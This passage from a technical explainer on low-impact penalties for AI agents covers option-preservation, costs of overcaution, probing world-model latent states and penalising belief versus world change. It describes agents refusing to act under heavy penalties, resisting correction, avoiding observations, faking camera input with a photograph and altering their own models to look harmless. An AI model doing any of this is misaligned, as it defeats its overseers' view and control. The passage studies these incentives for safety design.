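with future rewards discounted by an extra factor of $1-p$ per step. The expectations are over the reward functions the user might have, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve under $R$ starting from $s$. The second term therefore rewards keeping options open. Its weight relative to the first is $p/(1-p)$, which plays the role of $\lambda$ in AUP. If the agent expects a correction after ten steps on average, $p$ is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11. If it expects no correction at all, the weight is 0, because it will never have a use for the other options.

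Turner and colleagues tested AUP by this standard in two of the earlier gridworlds, revealing the true reward after ten steps. They compared it with an agent that had pursued only the original task. The AUP agent did better on 780 of 1,000 random reward functions in the level with the crate, but on only 493 in the level with the person. In both levels, it did much better when the true reward penalized the side effect and lost little when the true reward favoured it. Preserving options therefore helped a lot with the mistakes AUP was meant to prevent, but less consistently when the true reward was random.

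In the game, the agent observes the complete state of the world. If it has no feature for the rug, none of the reward functions it considers can distinguish a clean rug from a dirty one, so it has no reason to keep the rug clean until Ana explains what she wants. By then the rug may already be dirty. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to preserve its own options might prevent people from correcting it.

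### What overcaution costs

A penalty that does not depend on the user's values also restricts the agent when the user doesn't mind the side effect. If the agent represents the rug and $\beta$ is above 4, it takes the long route for Ben as well, which adds two pushes per delivery with no benefit to him. A scratch on the underside of a table, represented as present or absent, would carry the same penalty of 0.5 as the dirty rug if the agent could not repair the scratch.

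If the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is too high, the agent stops doing its task. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could not pursue any auxiliary goal afterwards. Reaching the goal therefore earned a reward of 1 and a penalty of $\lambda$, for a total of $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished. In SafeLife, the agent also stopped moving when $\lambda$ was high enough.

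A designer can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent completes its task, so that the agent at first fails by doing nothing rather than by causing damage. But this does not alert the designer to a rug that the agent does not represent. The rug stays clean while the agent stays still, but once the weight is low enough for the agent to deliver the box, it has no more reason than before to avoid the rug.

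*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to scoring functions other than $Q$-values and automatically adjusts the weight $\lambda$ while the agent is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This adjustment requires a person or system to detect those outcomes, so the guarantee would not cover undetected dirt.

Two other studies from 2026 measure how caution reduces an agent's usefulness, although they penalize specified violations or harms instead of lost options. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty but no reward for completing the task reduced task success to zero in every run. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for this harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours designed as traps, but also reduced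 the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The results suggest that an automatic check that reported downstream errors can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them. The check gave the agents information about the consequences, which a larger penalty does not provide.

### Combining it with a learned penalty

A penalty for lost options needs no feedback, while a learned penalty can reflect what a particular user minds. The agent can use both by maximizing

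$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(\phi(s_t),\phi(b_t))-\hat N(\phi(s_t),a_t),$$

where $d$ measures lost options and $\hat N$ is the penalty learned from feedback. The first penalty covers irreversible changes that nobody has commented on. The second can cover changes the agent could undo but the user dislikes anyway, such as leaving a door open.

Adding the two would still make the agent too cautious for Ben. Krakovna and colleagues suggest treating the penalty for lost options as a prior for the learned reward, a starting assumption that feedback can revise. They also suggest learning from human feedback how much each state's reachability should count, or which future tasks are likely. An agent with a rug feature would begin by avoiding the rug for everyone. After Ben had explicitly approved several pushes over it, the agent could reduce the weight on keeping the rug clean and take the short route,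 but it could not do so just because he hadn't complained.

If the rug is missing from the representation, adding the two penalties doesn't protect it, but contradictions in Ana's feedback can still reveal that something is missing. The designer should therefore keep collecting her feedback even if the penalty for lost options seems to be working.

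## Finding out what a learned world model leaves out

In the examples so far, the agent's representation was a short list of named features, so anyone could check whether it included the rug. An agent that works from camera images usually has to learn its representation, together with a world model that predicts how the representation changes when the agent acts. The learned representation is a list of unnamed numbers, so a designer has to run experiments to find out whether it includes the rug.

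### Learning without labels

The training data are recordings of what the agent's sensors registered and which actions it took. Nobody labels the objects in them. One neural network, the encoder $E$, turns each image $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$ called the latent state. A second network $f$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action $a_t$:

$$z_t=E(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t).$$

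Training adjusts both networks to reduce a loss that measures their errors. The agent can then plan by running $f$ forward on different sequences of actions. The encoder serves as the map $\phi$, and it aliases a clean rug and a dirty one if it gives both the same latent state.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a world model whose encoder compresses a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into a latent state of 4,096 numbers. The encoder has to discard some detail, and the choice of loss function largely determines which detail it discards.

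### What each objective can drop

In *pixel reconstruction*, a decoder redraws the image from the latent state, and the loss adds up the squared error of every pixel. This gives the encoder some incentive to retain everything visible, but small objects contribute very little to the loss. A vase of 4 by 4 pixels in a 64-by-64 image covers 16 of 4,096 pixels. If errors are similar across the image, the vase contributes about 0.4% of the loss, so reducing the error in the rest of the image by 0.4% helps as much as reconstructing the vase perfectly. A sharper camera doesn't change this proportion. Dirt contributes even less, because a stain of the same size with a tenth of the vase's contrast adds only a hundredth as much squared error.

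In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) describe "object vanishing" in five simulated robot tasks, where Dreamer, a widely used world-model agent, failed to encode small or thin objects that the task depended on. In *MuDreamer* (2024), a later version of Dreamer received images of a simulated robot in front of driving videos. It reconstructed the details of the videos but left out the robot's body.

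One remedy is to give some pixels more weight. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights them by how strongly they affect the controller's actions, since most of the image is background that does not affect those actions. With this weighting, the model would retain a ball that the agent has to catch. But if the rug does not affect the controller's actions, the same weighting would make the model more likely to leave it out.

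*Latent prediction* doesn't redraw anything. The loss compares the predicted latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ with the actual one, and an extra term stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, analyse which features survive when they can't all fit. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set

$$S^*=\arg\max_S\, I\bigl(Y_t(S);Y_{t+1}(S)\bigr),$$

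where $Y_t(S)$ contains the values of the features in $S$ at time $t$, and the maximum is over sets that exactly fill the latent state. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the current values reduce uncertainty about the next ones. Features that barely change are therefore cheap to keep. Levy and colleagues use this to explain a result from *MotionJEPA* (2026), in which a model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. An unpredictable feature can survive if it helps to predict others. In their own experiments, a traffic light that changed at random became easier to recover from the latent state as it gained more influence over the images beside it.

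Dirt on a rug is predictable because it stays there, but so is every detail of the wallpaper, and the encoder has limited space for all of them. If the recordings rarely show a dirty rug, distinguishing dirty rugs from clean ones also does little to improve prediction. Levy and colleagues suggest that giving the predictor the agent's action as an input favours features the agent affects. That would help with side effects, but they have not tested it with real actions.

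*Contrastive learning* trains the network to pick the image in a batch that matches a given latent state. Okada and Taniguchi replaced reconstruction with this objective and got better scores on the tasks with vanishing objects. The encoder still needs only enough information to tell the images in the batch apart. The robot's position may be enough if it differs in each image.

*Inverse dynamics* trains the network to recover the action from two successive latent states. This encourages the network to represent whatever the agent moves, but not everything it changes. If the box has moved to the right, the agent must have pushed it that way, so the network doesn't need to represent the dirt on the rug to infer the action.

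The narrowest objective is to predict only the task reward, or the total future reward. Neither depends on the rug in our example. Designers often combine objectives. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) describes TD-MPC2 as learning from latent prediction together with reward and value prediction.

### Enough information for any reward

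Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which objectives keep enough information for an agent to act optimally. They proved that it is enough to maximize

$$I(Z_{t+1};Z_t,A_t),$$

the information that the current latent state and action give about the next latent state. Two related objectives can fail, one that leaves out the action and one that uses inverse dynamics.

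Both failures appeared in a game in which the agent catches falling fruit. The inverse objective captured the fruit's position poorly, because the agent doesn't control the fruit. In a second version, the agent also had to open a gripper. The objective without actions failed to capture whether the gripper was open, because the next action alone determines that and the current state doesn't help predict it.

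The positive result holds for *every* reward function, including one that reflects Ana's dislike of dirt. So in principle, an encoder could preserve the information needed to protect her rug before anyone has mentioned it. But the proof assumes that the encoder receives the full state, that the data cover every state, and that training reaches the maximum. If the latent state is too small, training cannot reach the maximum, and the encoder may again keep details of the wallpaper instead of details of the rug.

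### The bird behind the curtain

Many designers don't want a representation that works for every reward, because irrelevant detail slows learning and causes planning errors. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) sort information by whether the agent can affect it and whether it bears on the task reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares a bird resting nearby.

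| | Affects the sunlight let in | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The person can influence it | Curtain | Bird |
| The person cannot influence it | Weather | Distant plane |

They conclude that the agent can safely discard information about the bird, which is correct for the task of letting in sunlight. But scaring the bird is a side effect, and the broken vase and the dirty rug belong in the same cell of the table. Some side effects do interfere with the task, like a crumpled rug that blocks the agent's way, but most unnoticed ones are controllable and irrelevant to the reward.

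Wang and colleagues offer two versions of their method. One removes only what the agent cannot influence, so it keeps the bird. The other also removes whatever doesn't affect the reward, so it drops the bird by design. *TaskSense* (2026) goes further by filtering out irrelevant parts of the image before the encoder receives them. *CF-JEPA* (2026) keeps only the controllable part for control and uses no reward data, so it should keep the bird.

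*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tests features that the agent can or can't control, and that are or aren't relevant to reward. Four objectives that ignore reward, including latent prediction and inverse dynamics, lost a feature that mattered to the task but was outside the agent's control, like a traffic light. A classifier recovered that feature from the latent state with about 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding reward to the objective raised accuracy to 100%, but the latent state then kept all the reward-relevant features and no others. It would therefore omit something the agent can affect but isn't rewarded for, such as a vase it could break. Reconstruction kept every feature, including the distractions.

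A designer can also separate the four kinds of information without discarding any. Jha and colleagues divide the latent state into four groups, one for each kind, and train all four together to reproduce the original latent state. With this division, their planner's average score on familiar tasks rose from 0.175 to 0.199, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. They did not study side effects, but the group for controllable, irrelevant information would be a natural place to attach a penalty.

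Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the reward. If Ana's ratings are part of the reward during training, the rug becomes relevant, and training with the same methods favors keeping it. Timing matters because a classifier trained with safety labels on a finished latent state cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has already lost. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares this use of safety labels with two others, adding the labels to the world model's loss and training a separate encoder on them.

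### Overheated wax and invisible stiffness

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the latent state lacks a variable that safety depends on. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter trained inside the world model determined when to override the robot's ordinary behaviour. With a colour camera and an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed 85% of the time. Using infrared images only during training made the robot safer when it later worked from the colour camera, but also more cautious.

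A world model's encoder can lose information that a sensor supplies. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, stiffness and drag. They measured how well a linear model could recover stiffness from the latent state, using $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When the world model received touch readings but was trained to predict only future latent states, $R^2$ was about 0. When it was also trained to predict the touch readings, $R^2$ rose to 0.50. A network trained directly on the sensor data reached 0.78.

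The same thing happened with recordings from a real robot. An encoder with random weights preserved the current contact force well ($R^2=0.91$). After the encoder was trained to predict only latent states, $R^2$ fell below 0. When it was trained to predict pose and force as well, $R^2$ was 0.88. Giving an agent a sensor for rugs therefore doesn't guarantee that its latent state will include them.

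### How to audit a latent state

These experiments suggest a procedure for checking a particular world model. Suppose the designer wants to check whether it records dirt on the rug.

1. **List the variables of concern.** The most important are things the agent can change that have no bearing on its task reward, such as the vase and the rug.
2. **Vary each one alone in simulation.** The designer generates pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the rug is dirty, with the rug, furniture and robot in many different places, so that location gives no clue to the dirt.
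3. **Train a probe.** A probe is a small model that tries to recover the variable from the latent state while the encoder stays fixed. The designer also trains a network on the raw sensor data for comparison, and tests both in rooms that neither has encountered.
4. **Test the effects of actions.** From the same starting state, the designer runs the world model on two plans, one that pushes the box over the rug and one that goes around it. The probe reads the predicted dirt in each case, and the simulator supplies the true answer.

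In step 3, accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of the test rugs are clean, a probe that always answers "clean" is 90% accurate. Kim and colleagues instead estimate what fraction of the uncertainty about the variable the probe removes:

$$\frac{H(Y)-C}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before looking at the latent state, and $C$ is the probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy. A probe that gives every rug a 90% chance of being clean scores 0. In the wax experiment, the fraction was 0.221 with the colour camera and 0.801 with the infrared one. The corresponding accuracies were 87% and 97%, which make the colour camera look nearly adequate.

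Step 4 is necessary because a world model can encode an object and then lose it while predicting. In a simulated task from *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), an object disappeared from one model's predictions while a robot was carrying it and reappeared only in the basket. Jha and colleagues also note that video world models can predict plausible frames that don't reflect the action the agent took.

For this step, Tan and colleagues use the error

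$$E=\frac{\sum_i(\Delta\hat y_i-\Delta y_i)^2}{\sum_i(\Delta y_i)^2},$$

where $\Delta y_i$ is the true difference between the outcomes of the two plans in test $i$, and $\Delta\hat y_i$ is the predicted difference. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that predicts no difference scores 1. If pushing over the rug always raises the dirt level by 1 and the model always predicts a rise of 0.2, the error is $(0.2-1)^2=0.64$.

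The combination of results indicates where the problem is.

| Recoverable from raw sensor data? | Recoverable from the latent state? | Effects of actions predicted? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Sensors |
| Yes | No | No | Encoder |
| Yes | Yes | No | Dynamics model |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Planner or penalty, if damage continues |

A model can also fail to predict how actions change a variable that its latent state records because another variable is missing. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The latent state recorded a spill once it had happened, but a model without touch data could not detect whether the bottle was full. It rated a spill unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one.

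A probe can also miss information that the encoder has kept, because the probe is too simple or has too little training data. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), a nonlinear probe recovered a block's angle better than a linear one. In *PhyLatent* (2026), a probe of an existing world model reached an $R^2$ of 0.27 with 1% of the available training examples and 0.74 with all of them. The designer should try a stronger probe and more data before concluding that the encoder has left out the rug.

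If it has, the designer can train the world model to predict dirt, as Tan and colleagues did with touch. The designer then has to repeat the whole audit, because a repair that adds information about the rug could make the model lose information about the vase. When Levy and colleagues trained a small model to reconstruct one image in a collage, its latent state also kept more information about the image that helped to predict that one, but less about two unrelated images.

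### Recoverable but unused

A successful probe shows that a variable can be recovered from the latent state, but not that the rest of the system uses it. In one of the models that Tan and colleagues trained, a probe could recover drag almost perfectly from objects gliding freely, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could recover task variables from the networks' internal states, but removing the directions the probes relied on changed the networks' behaviour about as little as removing random ones.

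A penalty can give little or no weight to a recoverable variable because of how it measures change. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance between the current latent state and the baseline. Moving the box changes ten of the numbers by 1 each, while dirtying the rug changes one number by 0.1. The box adds 10 to the penalty and the dirt adds 0.01. A probe could easily detect the dirt, but the agent would have almost no incentive to prevent it. The penalty may also use only part of the latent state, or compress it further, as the SafeLife agent's penalty did when it compressed each image to a single number.

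The designer therefore has to test the penalty and the planner directly. To test the penalty, the designer can give it two latent states from scenes that differ only in the dirt and compare the results. To test the planner, the designer can run it with the rug on the short route and then with the rug rolled up. If the penalty already includes Ana's objection, the agent should take the long route in the first case and the short one in the second.

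If the penalty does respond, the designer can edit the latent state to check whether it is responding to the dirt. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) reviews methods for removing or changing one piece of information in a network, and stresses that such an edit should leave unrelated information intact. If removing the information about the dirt changes the penalty no more than removing a random direction does, the penalty probably depends on something else.

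### Variables nobody listed

The audit would have revealed the missing rug only if someone had thought to include it in the list and in the simulator. If a model passes the audit for the vase, the door and twenty other objects, that provides little evidence about whether it would pass for another object.

A designer can partly get around this by starting from the encoder instead of a list. The designer collects pairs of real images that the encoder places close together and asks people to look for differences between them. Someone might notice that one rug is clean and the other dirty, even though nobody had named rugs in advance. This works only if the recordings include a dirty rug and the dirt is visible to the camera.

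## Choosing whether to penalise changes in belief or changes in the world

An agent can have a variable for the dirt on a rug and still be unable to see whether the rug is dirty, because a sofa is in the way or the lights are off. It then has to work with probabilities, and its designer has to decide whether to penalise changes in those probabilities or changes in the rug. The two can differ greatly, and penalising changes in belief can give the agent a reason not to look at the rug, since looking could change what it believes.

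### Beliefs about hidden state

The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends the MDP with a set of observations and the probability $P(o\mid s)$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. The agent receives only the observations, not the state, so it keeps a belief state $B$, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) also describes a factored version, in which the agent keeps a separate distribution for each feature.

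After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$B'(s')=\frac{P(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,B(s)}{P(o\mid B,a)}.$$

Suppose an agent carries a box past a vase in the dark and has a 0.2 chance of breaking it. Its microphone registers a crash in 90% of cases when the vase breaks and in 10% when it doesn't. If the agent hears a crash, its probability that the vase is broken rises to $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or about 0.69. If it hears nothing, the probability falls to about 0.03. It hears a crash with probability 0.26, so the weighted average of the two is still 0.2. Whenever an agent updates correctly, its average belief after an observation equals its belief before it.

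The belief state summarises everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the future. As *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) explains, this allows the agent to treat the problem as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for a belief is then the average reward over the possible states,

$$\sum_s r(s,a)\,B(s),$$

as *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) sets out. This average is linear in the belief.

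A designer could choose a reward that depends on beliefs in some other way. But *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* points out that an MDP defined on beliefs can produce a policy that isn't optimal for any POMDP. A penalty on beliefs may therefore produce behaviour that no preference about the world would justify.

### Three definitions of impact

*Belief distance* compares what the agent would believe about the world after acting, $B_a$, with what it would believe after doing nothing, $B_\varnothing$:

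$$D(B_a,B_\varnothing).$$

*The mathematics of reduced impact* contains an early version of this idea. An AI deciding whether to output a piece of source code uses the same evidence to compute two probability distributions over future worlds, one assuming that an event $X$ happens and the other, which serves as the safe baseline, assuming that it doesn't. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a related proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in which future events should be about equally probable whether the agent acts or not.

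*Expected change* measures how far apart the two resulting states are, and averages this over the agent's uncertainty:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(s_a,s_\varnothing)\bigr].$$

Here $s_a$ is the state after the action, $s_\varnothing$ is the state that would have followed inaction, and the agent's model gives the probability of each *pair* of states. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, gives a similar formula, the expected distance between the outcomes of following a policy and doing nothing. Naiff and Goel apply the same idea to a long list of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. They note that if the agent itself estimates the features and the transitions, the result is only the agent's belief about its impact.

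*Measured change* is $d(s_a,s_\varnothing)$ for the true states, as somebody other than the agent determines it.

All three definitions give the same number if the agent observes the state itself, as in the 2018 method of Krakovna and colleagues, and has a complete and correct model of a deterministic world. They give different numbers once something is hidden from the agent.

### A switch that may be on or off

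Suppose an agent flips a switch inside a closed cabinet and thinks the switch is equally likely to be on or off. Its belief is 50% on and 50% off with or without the flip, so the belief distance is 0. But the flip changes the switch's position whether it started on or off, so if a changed switch counts as 1, the expected change is 1. Someone who looked inside the cabinet before and after the flip would also measure a change of 1.

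The calculation depends on pairing the states correctly. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* defines the reward for a change in belief as an average over pairs of states, one from the old belief and one from the new. If a programmer drew the two states independently to compute a penalty for the switch, the states would differ half the time, giving a penalty of 0.5. Leaving the switch alone would give the same penalty, so the penalty would not discourage flipping it.

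| Probability that the switch is on | Belief distance of a flip | Expected change of a flip | Independent draws, flip | Independent draws, no flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty based on belief distance shrinks as the agent knows less about the switch, and is smallest when the agent has no information about it. If the switch might control somebody's freezer, the penalty should be larger when the agent knows less.

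The choice of definition also affects which actions the agent would ask about. Arbital suggests that even an imperfect measure of impact could help by listing a plan's largest effects for a person to check. The hidden switch would be at the bottom of the list if effects were sorted by belief distance, but would rank equally with a switch whose position the agent could see if they were sorted by expected change.

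### What looking does to the penalty

The agent in the dark has a 0.2 chance of breaking the vase, and it can switch on a light afterwards to find out. Let $p$ be its probability that the vase is broken. A penalty of $p$ is 0.2 if the agent doesn't look. If it looks, the penalty is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.2. A penalty of $p^2$ is 0.04 if the agent doesn't look and averages 0.2 if it does. Leaving the light off therefore lowers the expected penalty by 0.16, although it doesn't make the vase any less likely to be broken.

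The table adds two other penalties and the case where the agent only listens for a crash.

| Penalty | Neither looks nor listens | Only listens | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $p^2$ | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| $\sqrt p$ | 0.447 | 0.338 | 0.2 |
| $-\ln(1-p)$ | 0.223 | 0.327 | Infinite |

The pattern follows from the rule that looking leaves the agent's beliefs the same on average. Looking does spread those beliefs towards 0 and 1, which raises the average of a convex penalty, one that curves upward like $p^2$. It lowers the average of a concave penalty like $\sqrt p$, which would reward the agent for inspecting things for no practical purpose. Only a linear penalty has the same average whether or not the agent looks.

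The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, from the belief that the vase is certainly intact to the agent's new belief. An agent with this penalty would give up any amount of task reward to avoid looking. Arbital warns about unbounded penalties in general, using the example of a proposed formula whose denominator could approach zero. An agent with that formula would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

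An agent that avoids looking can also leave damage it would otherwise have reduced. Suppose the vase has a 0.2 chance of being broken, and the agent can lose 0.1 of reward to sweep up the pieces, which halves the damage from 1 to 0.5. If the penalty equals the expected damage, the agent's expected loss is 0.2 if it ignores the vase and $0.2\times(0.1+0.5)=0.12$ if it looks and sweeps when necessary, so it would give up as much as 0.08 of reward to look. If the penalty is the square of the expected damage, the expected loss is 0.04 if it ignores the vase and $0.2\times(0.1+0.25)=0.07$ if it looks, so it leaves the light off and doesn't sweep up any broken pieces.

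A designer might try to prevent this by fixing the penalty when the agent acts, so that later observations can't change it, but this can give the agent an incentive to avoid information before it acts. Suppose one table in five is wobbly, and walking past a vase breaks it only if its table is wobbly. Taking a detour reduces the agent's reward by 0.5, so checking the table and detouring only when necessary reduces it by 0.1 on average. Walking past without checking incurs a penalty of 0.2 if the penalty is linear, but only 0.04 if it is squared, so the agent with the squared penalty doesn't check.

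Belief distance can discourage looking even without squaring. The agent that flipped the hidden switch has a belief distance of 0. If it opens the cabinet and sees that the switch is off, it can infer that the switch would otherwise have been on. Its two beliefs are then certain and opposite, so the distance rises to 1. For any convex distance, including all the usual ones, looking never lowers the average distance. If the agent learns both what happened and what would have happened, the average belief distance equals the expected change. Penalising expected change therefore gives an ignorant agent the average penalty that a fully informed agent would receive.

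The agent must also use the same evidence for both beliefs, as in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. If it compared its belief before opening the cabinet with its belief afterwards, it would incur a penalty of 0.5 for finding out where the switch was, even if it never touched the switch.

### The case for belief distance

Expected change has its own serious problem with chaotic systems such as the weather. Almost anything the agent does moves some air, which eventually alters the position of every air molecule on Earth. If the measure includes those positions, every action has close to the maximum impact, so the penalty no longer affects what the agent chooses. Arbital adds that such an agent might as well cause a hurricane on purpose, since all the air would have moved anyway.

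Belief distance handles this better. Consider a lamp that is on when an odd number of ten switches are on, and an agent that is 90% sure of the position of each switch. Flipping any switch always changes whether the lamp is on, so the expected change in the world is 1. But the agent's probability that the lamp is on shifts by only $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. With fifty switches, the shift is about 0.00001. The weather depends on far more unknown inputs, so an ordinary movement barely shifts the agent's beliefs about next year's storms, but deliberately causing a hurricane would shift them a lot.

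Naiff and Goel take a similar view, arguing that by "side effects" people usually mean effects that somebody could predict to some extent. Arbital objects that this view confuses the agent's model of the world with the world itself, and might allow an agent to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

Whether a measure of changes in belief registers the poison depends on which beliefs it compares. Suppose the poison will make exactly one of 1,000 residents ill, and nobody would have become ill otherwise. Each resident's probability of illness rises by only 0.001, so a measure that takes the largest change for any one person will hardly register the poison. A measure that also includes the probability that somebody becomes ill will register it fully, because that probability rises from 0 to 1.

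If the poison replaces another cause of illness, a penalty on changes in belief misses the effect, whichever events it covers. If one random resident would have become ill anyway, and the agent prevents this but poisons a resident at random, its beliefs are the same as if it had done nothing. Yet there is a 99.9% chance that it has made a different person ill. A penalty on expected change in the world counts this, provided that the model tracks the residents individually.

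For a household robot, penalising expected change is the better choice, because vases, switches and rugs usually stay as they are until something acts on them. Belief distance makes more sense for variables that any action would scramble. A designer can use both, as long as the agent's ignorance reduces the penalty only for variables where that ignorance is unavoidable.

### What an outside measurement requires

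Expected change can give the hidden switch its full penalty because the model has a variable for the switch, and the agent can assign probabilities to that variable's values. The box-pushing agent has no variable for the rug, so no two states in its model differ in the rug's condition. The expected change to the rug is therefore 0, however uncertain the agent is about everything else.

| Case | Belief distance | Expected change | Measured change |
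|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the hidden switch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risking the vase without looking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 or 1, averaging 0.2 |
| Dirtying a rug that the model omits | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only measured change detects the dirty rug, but it requires much more than the other two. Somebody has to be able to see the rug and think to check it. They also need to know what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can observe directly. A photograph from before the run is a good substitute only if nothing else could have changed the room. If Ana has a dog, she would have to compare runs with and without the agent, or use a simulator that can run both from the same starting state. For software, a state diff can provide some of this information.

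The agent also receives the measurement only after the damage has happened. To avoid the same damage next time, the agent has to learn to predict the measured penalty from its own representation. If it represents only whether it is pushing, it will average the measurements over all pushes, just as it averaged Ana's feedback.

Measurements are more useful for checking the agent's model. If the model is right, the expected change equals the long-run average of the measured change. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance that the vase breaks on each trip, but the vase breaks in 40 of 200 simulated trips instead of the expected 10. The model has a variable for the vase but greatly underestimates the risk. If the model predicts no change but somebody finds dirt after every trip along the short route, the model probably has no variable for dirt.

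### Sensors and observation histories

A designer may not want to assume that the agent's model contains objects like vases. Naiff and Goel propose a version of the problem in which the agent has no access to the true transitions or to the rule that produces its observations. It has only an imperfect model that predicts the next observation from its history and action, and it has to infer both the baseline and its impact from that model. The measure of impact is then a function of two observation histories, the one the agent expects if it acts and the one it expects if it does nothing.

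This makes the penalty computable for an agent that learns from camera images, but it also lets the agent cheat by putting a photograph of the intact vase in front of its camera and then breaking the vase. If the photograph is good enough, the images afterwards match those the agent would have received by doing nothing, and the penalty for those images is zero. The penalty would still apply while the agent was visibly putting the photograph in place, or if the agent expected Ana to take the photograph down before the end of the period that the penalty covers. A harmless act such as turning on a lamp can incur a much larger penalty, because it changes almost every pixel.

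A penalty on expected change over world states is more robust to this trick. If the model represents the vase separately from its image, it predicts a broken vase behind the photograph, and the penalty remains 1. However, this penalty depends on what the agent infers is causing its sensor data. Arbital notes that somebody outside could manipulate those inferences, and suggests as one possible solution that the agent should not model such outsiders.

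Penalising changes in belief can lead an agent to interfere with sensors even when it isn't trying to hide anything. An agent with the squared penalty gains 0.16 by turning its camera away before it passes the vase. If Ana relies on the same camera, she loses her view too, so the agent's choice also affects what she believes.

Naiff and Goel also suggest that an agent might alter its own world model until its actions appear to have little impact. They think the incentive to do this is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a falsified model would both improve the agent's score and help it achieve goals in the real world.

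Whether an agent has an incentive to damage its model depends on which model it uses to compute later penalties. Suppose it considers deleting the vase from its model and then knocking the vase over. If the agent evaluates the whole plan with its present model, that model predicts a broken vase and the plan gets the full penalty. If the agent expects each penalty to come from whatever model it has at the time, it expects no penalty for the plan. Designers should therefore have the agent evaluate plans with its present model. This is only a partial solution for an agent that learns by trial and error, because training can reinforce any behaviour that happened to lower the penalty, including behaviour that damaged the model.

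### Open questions and the shortage of experiments

In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel describe the literature on imperfect world models in low-impact research as "lacking", and consider the problem as important as the choice of baseline or measure. They ask whether an agent could learn a measure of impact over observation histories from human data, and whether this would be easier than learning what people want. They also ask what would happen if the measure were slightly wrong, and whether even a restricted system such as a language model could get around it.

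They give some reasons to expect impact to be easier to learn than values. The measure has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions, since it only has to steer the agent away from higher-impact ones. Overestimating an impact reduces performance but not safety. People may also agree more about whether a change is big than about whether it is good, and where they disagree, the agent can use the highest estimate. The agent would then treat dirt on the rug as an impact in both Ana's and Ben's homes.

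These arguments about the measure are reasonable, but they don't solve the problem of the model. People who rate recordings of the agent's behaviour can only mark changes the recordings show. If a photograph hides the vase, they will rate the agent's impact as low, and the agent will learn a measure that permits the trick.

Few experiments test side-effect penalties when part of the world is hidden. The delayed-specification game of Turner and colleagues is formally a POMDP, but it hides only the reward function from the agent, so the gridworld results don't show how attainable utility preservation would handle a switch in a cabinet. One likely reason for the shortage of experiments is that POMDPs are in general far harder to solve than MDPs, as Turner and colleagues mention. The wax experiment of Kim and colleagues hid a relevant variable, the temperature, but it tested a filter for one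 specified danger instead of a penalty for change.

Saisubramanian and colleagues list partially observable settings as an open question in their survey. In these settings, they say, the agent has to attach feedback to a belief instead of a state, so the same belief can receive conflicting feedback. How the agent combines this feedback determines how sensitive it is to side effects.

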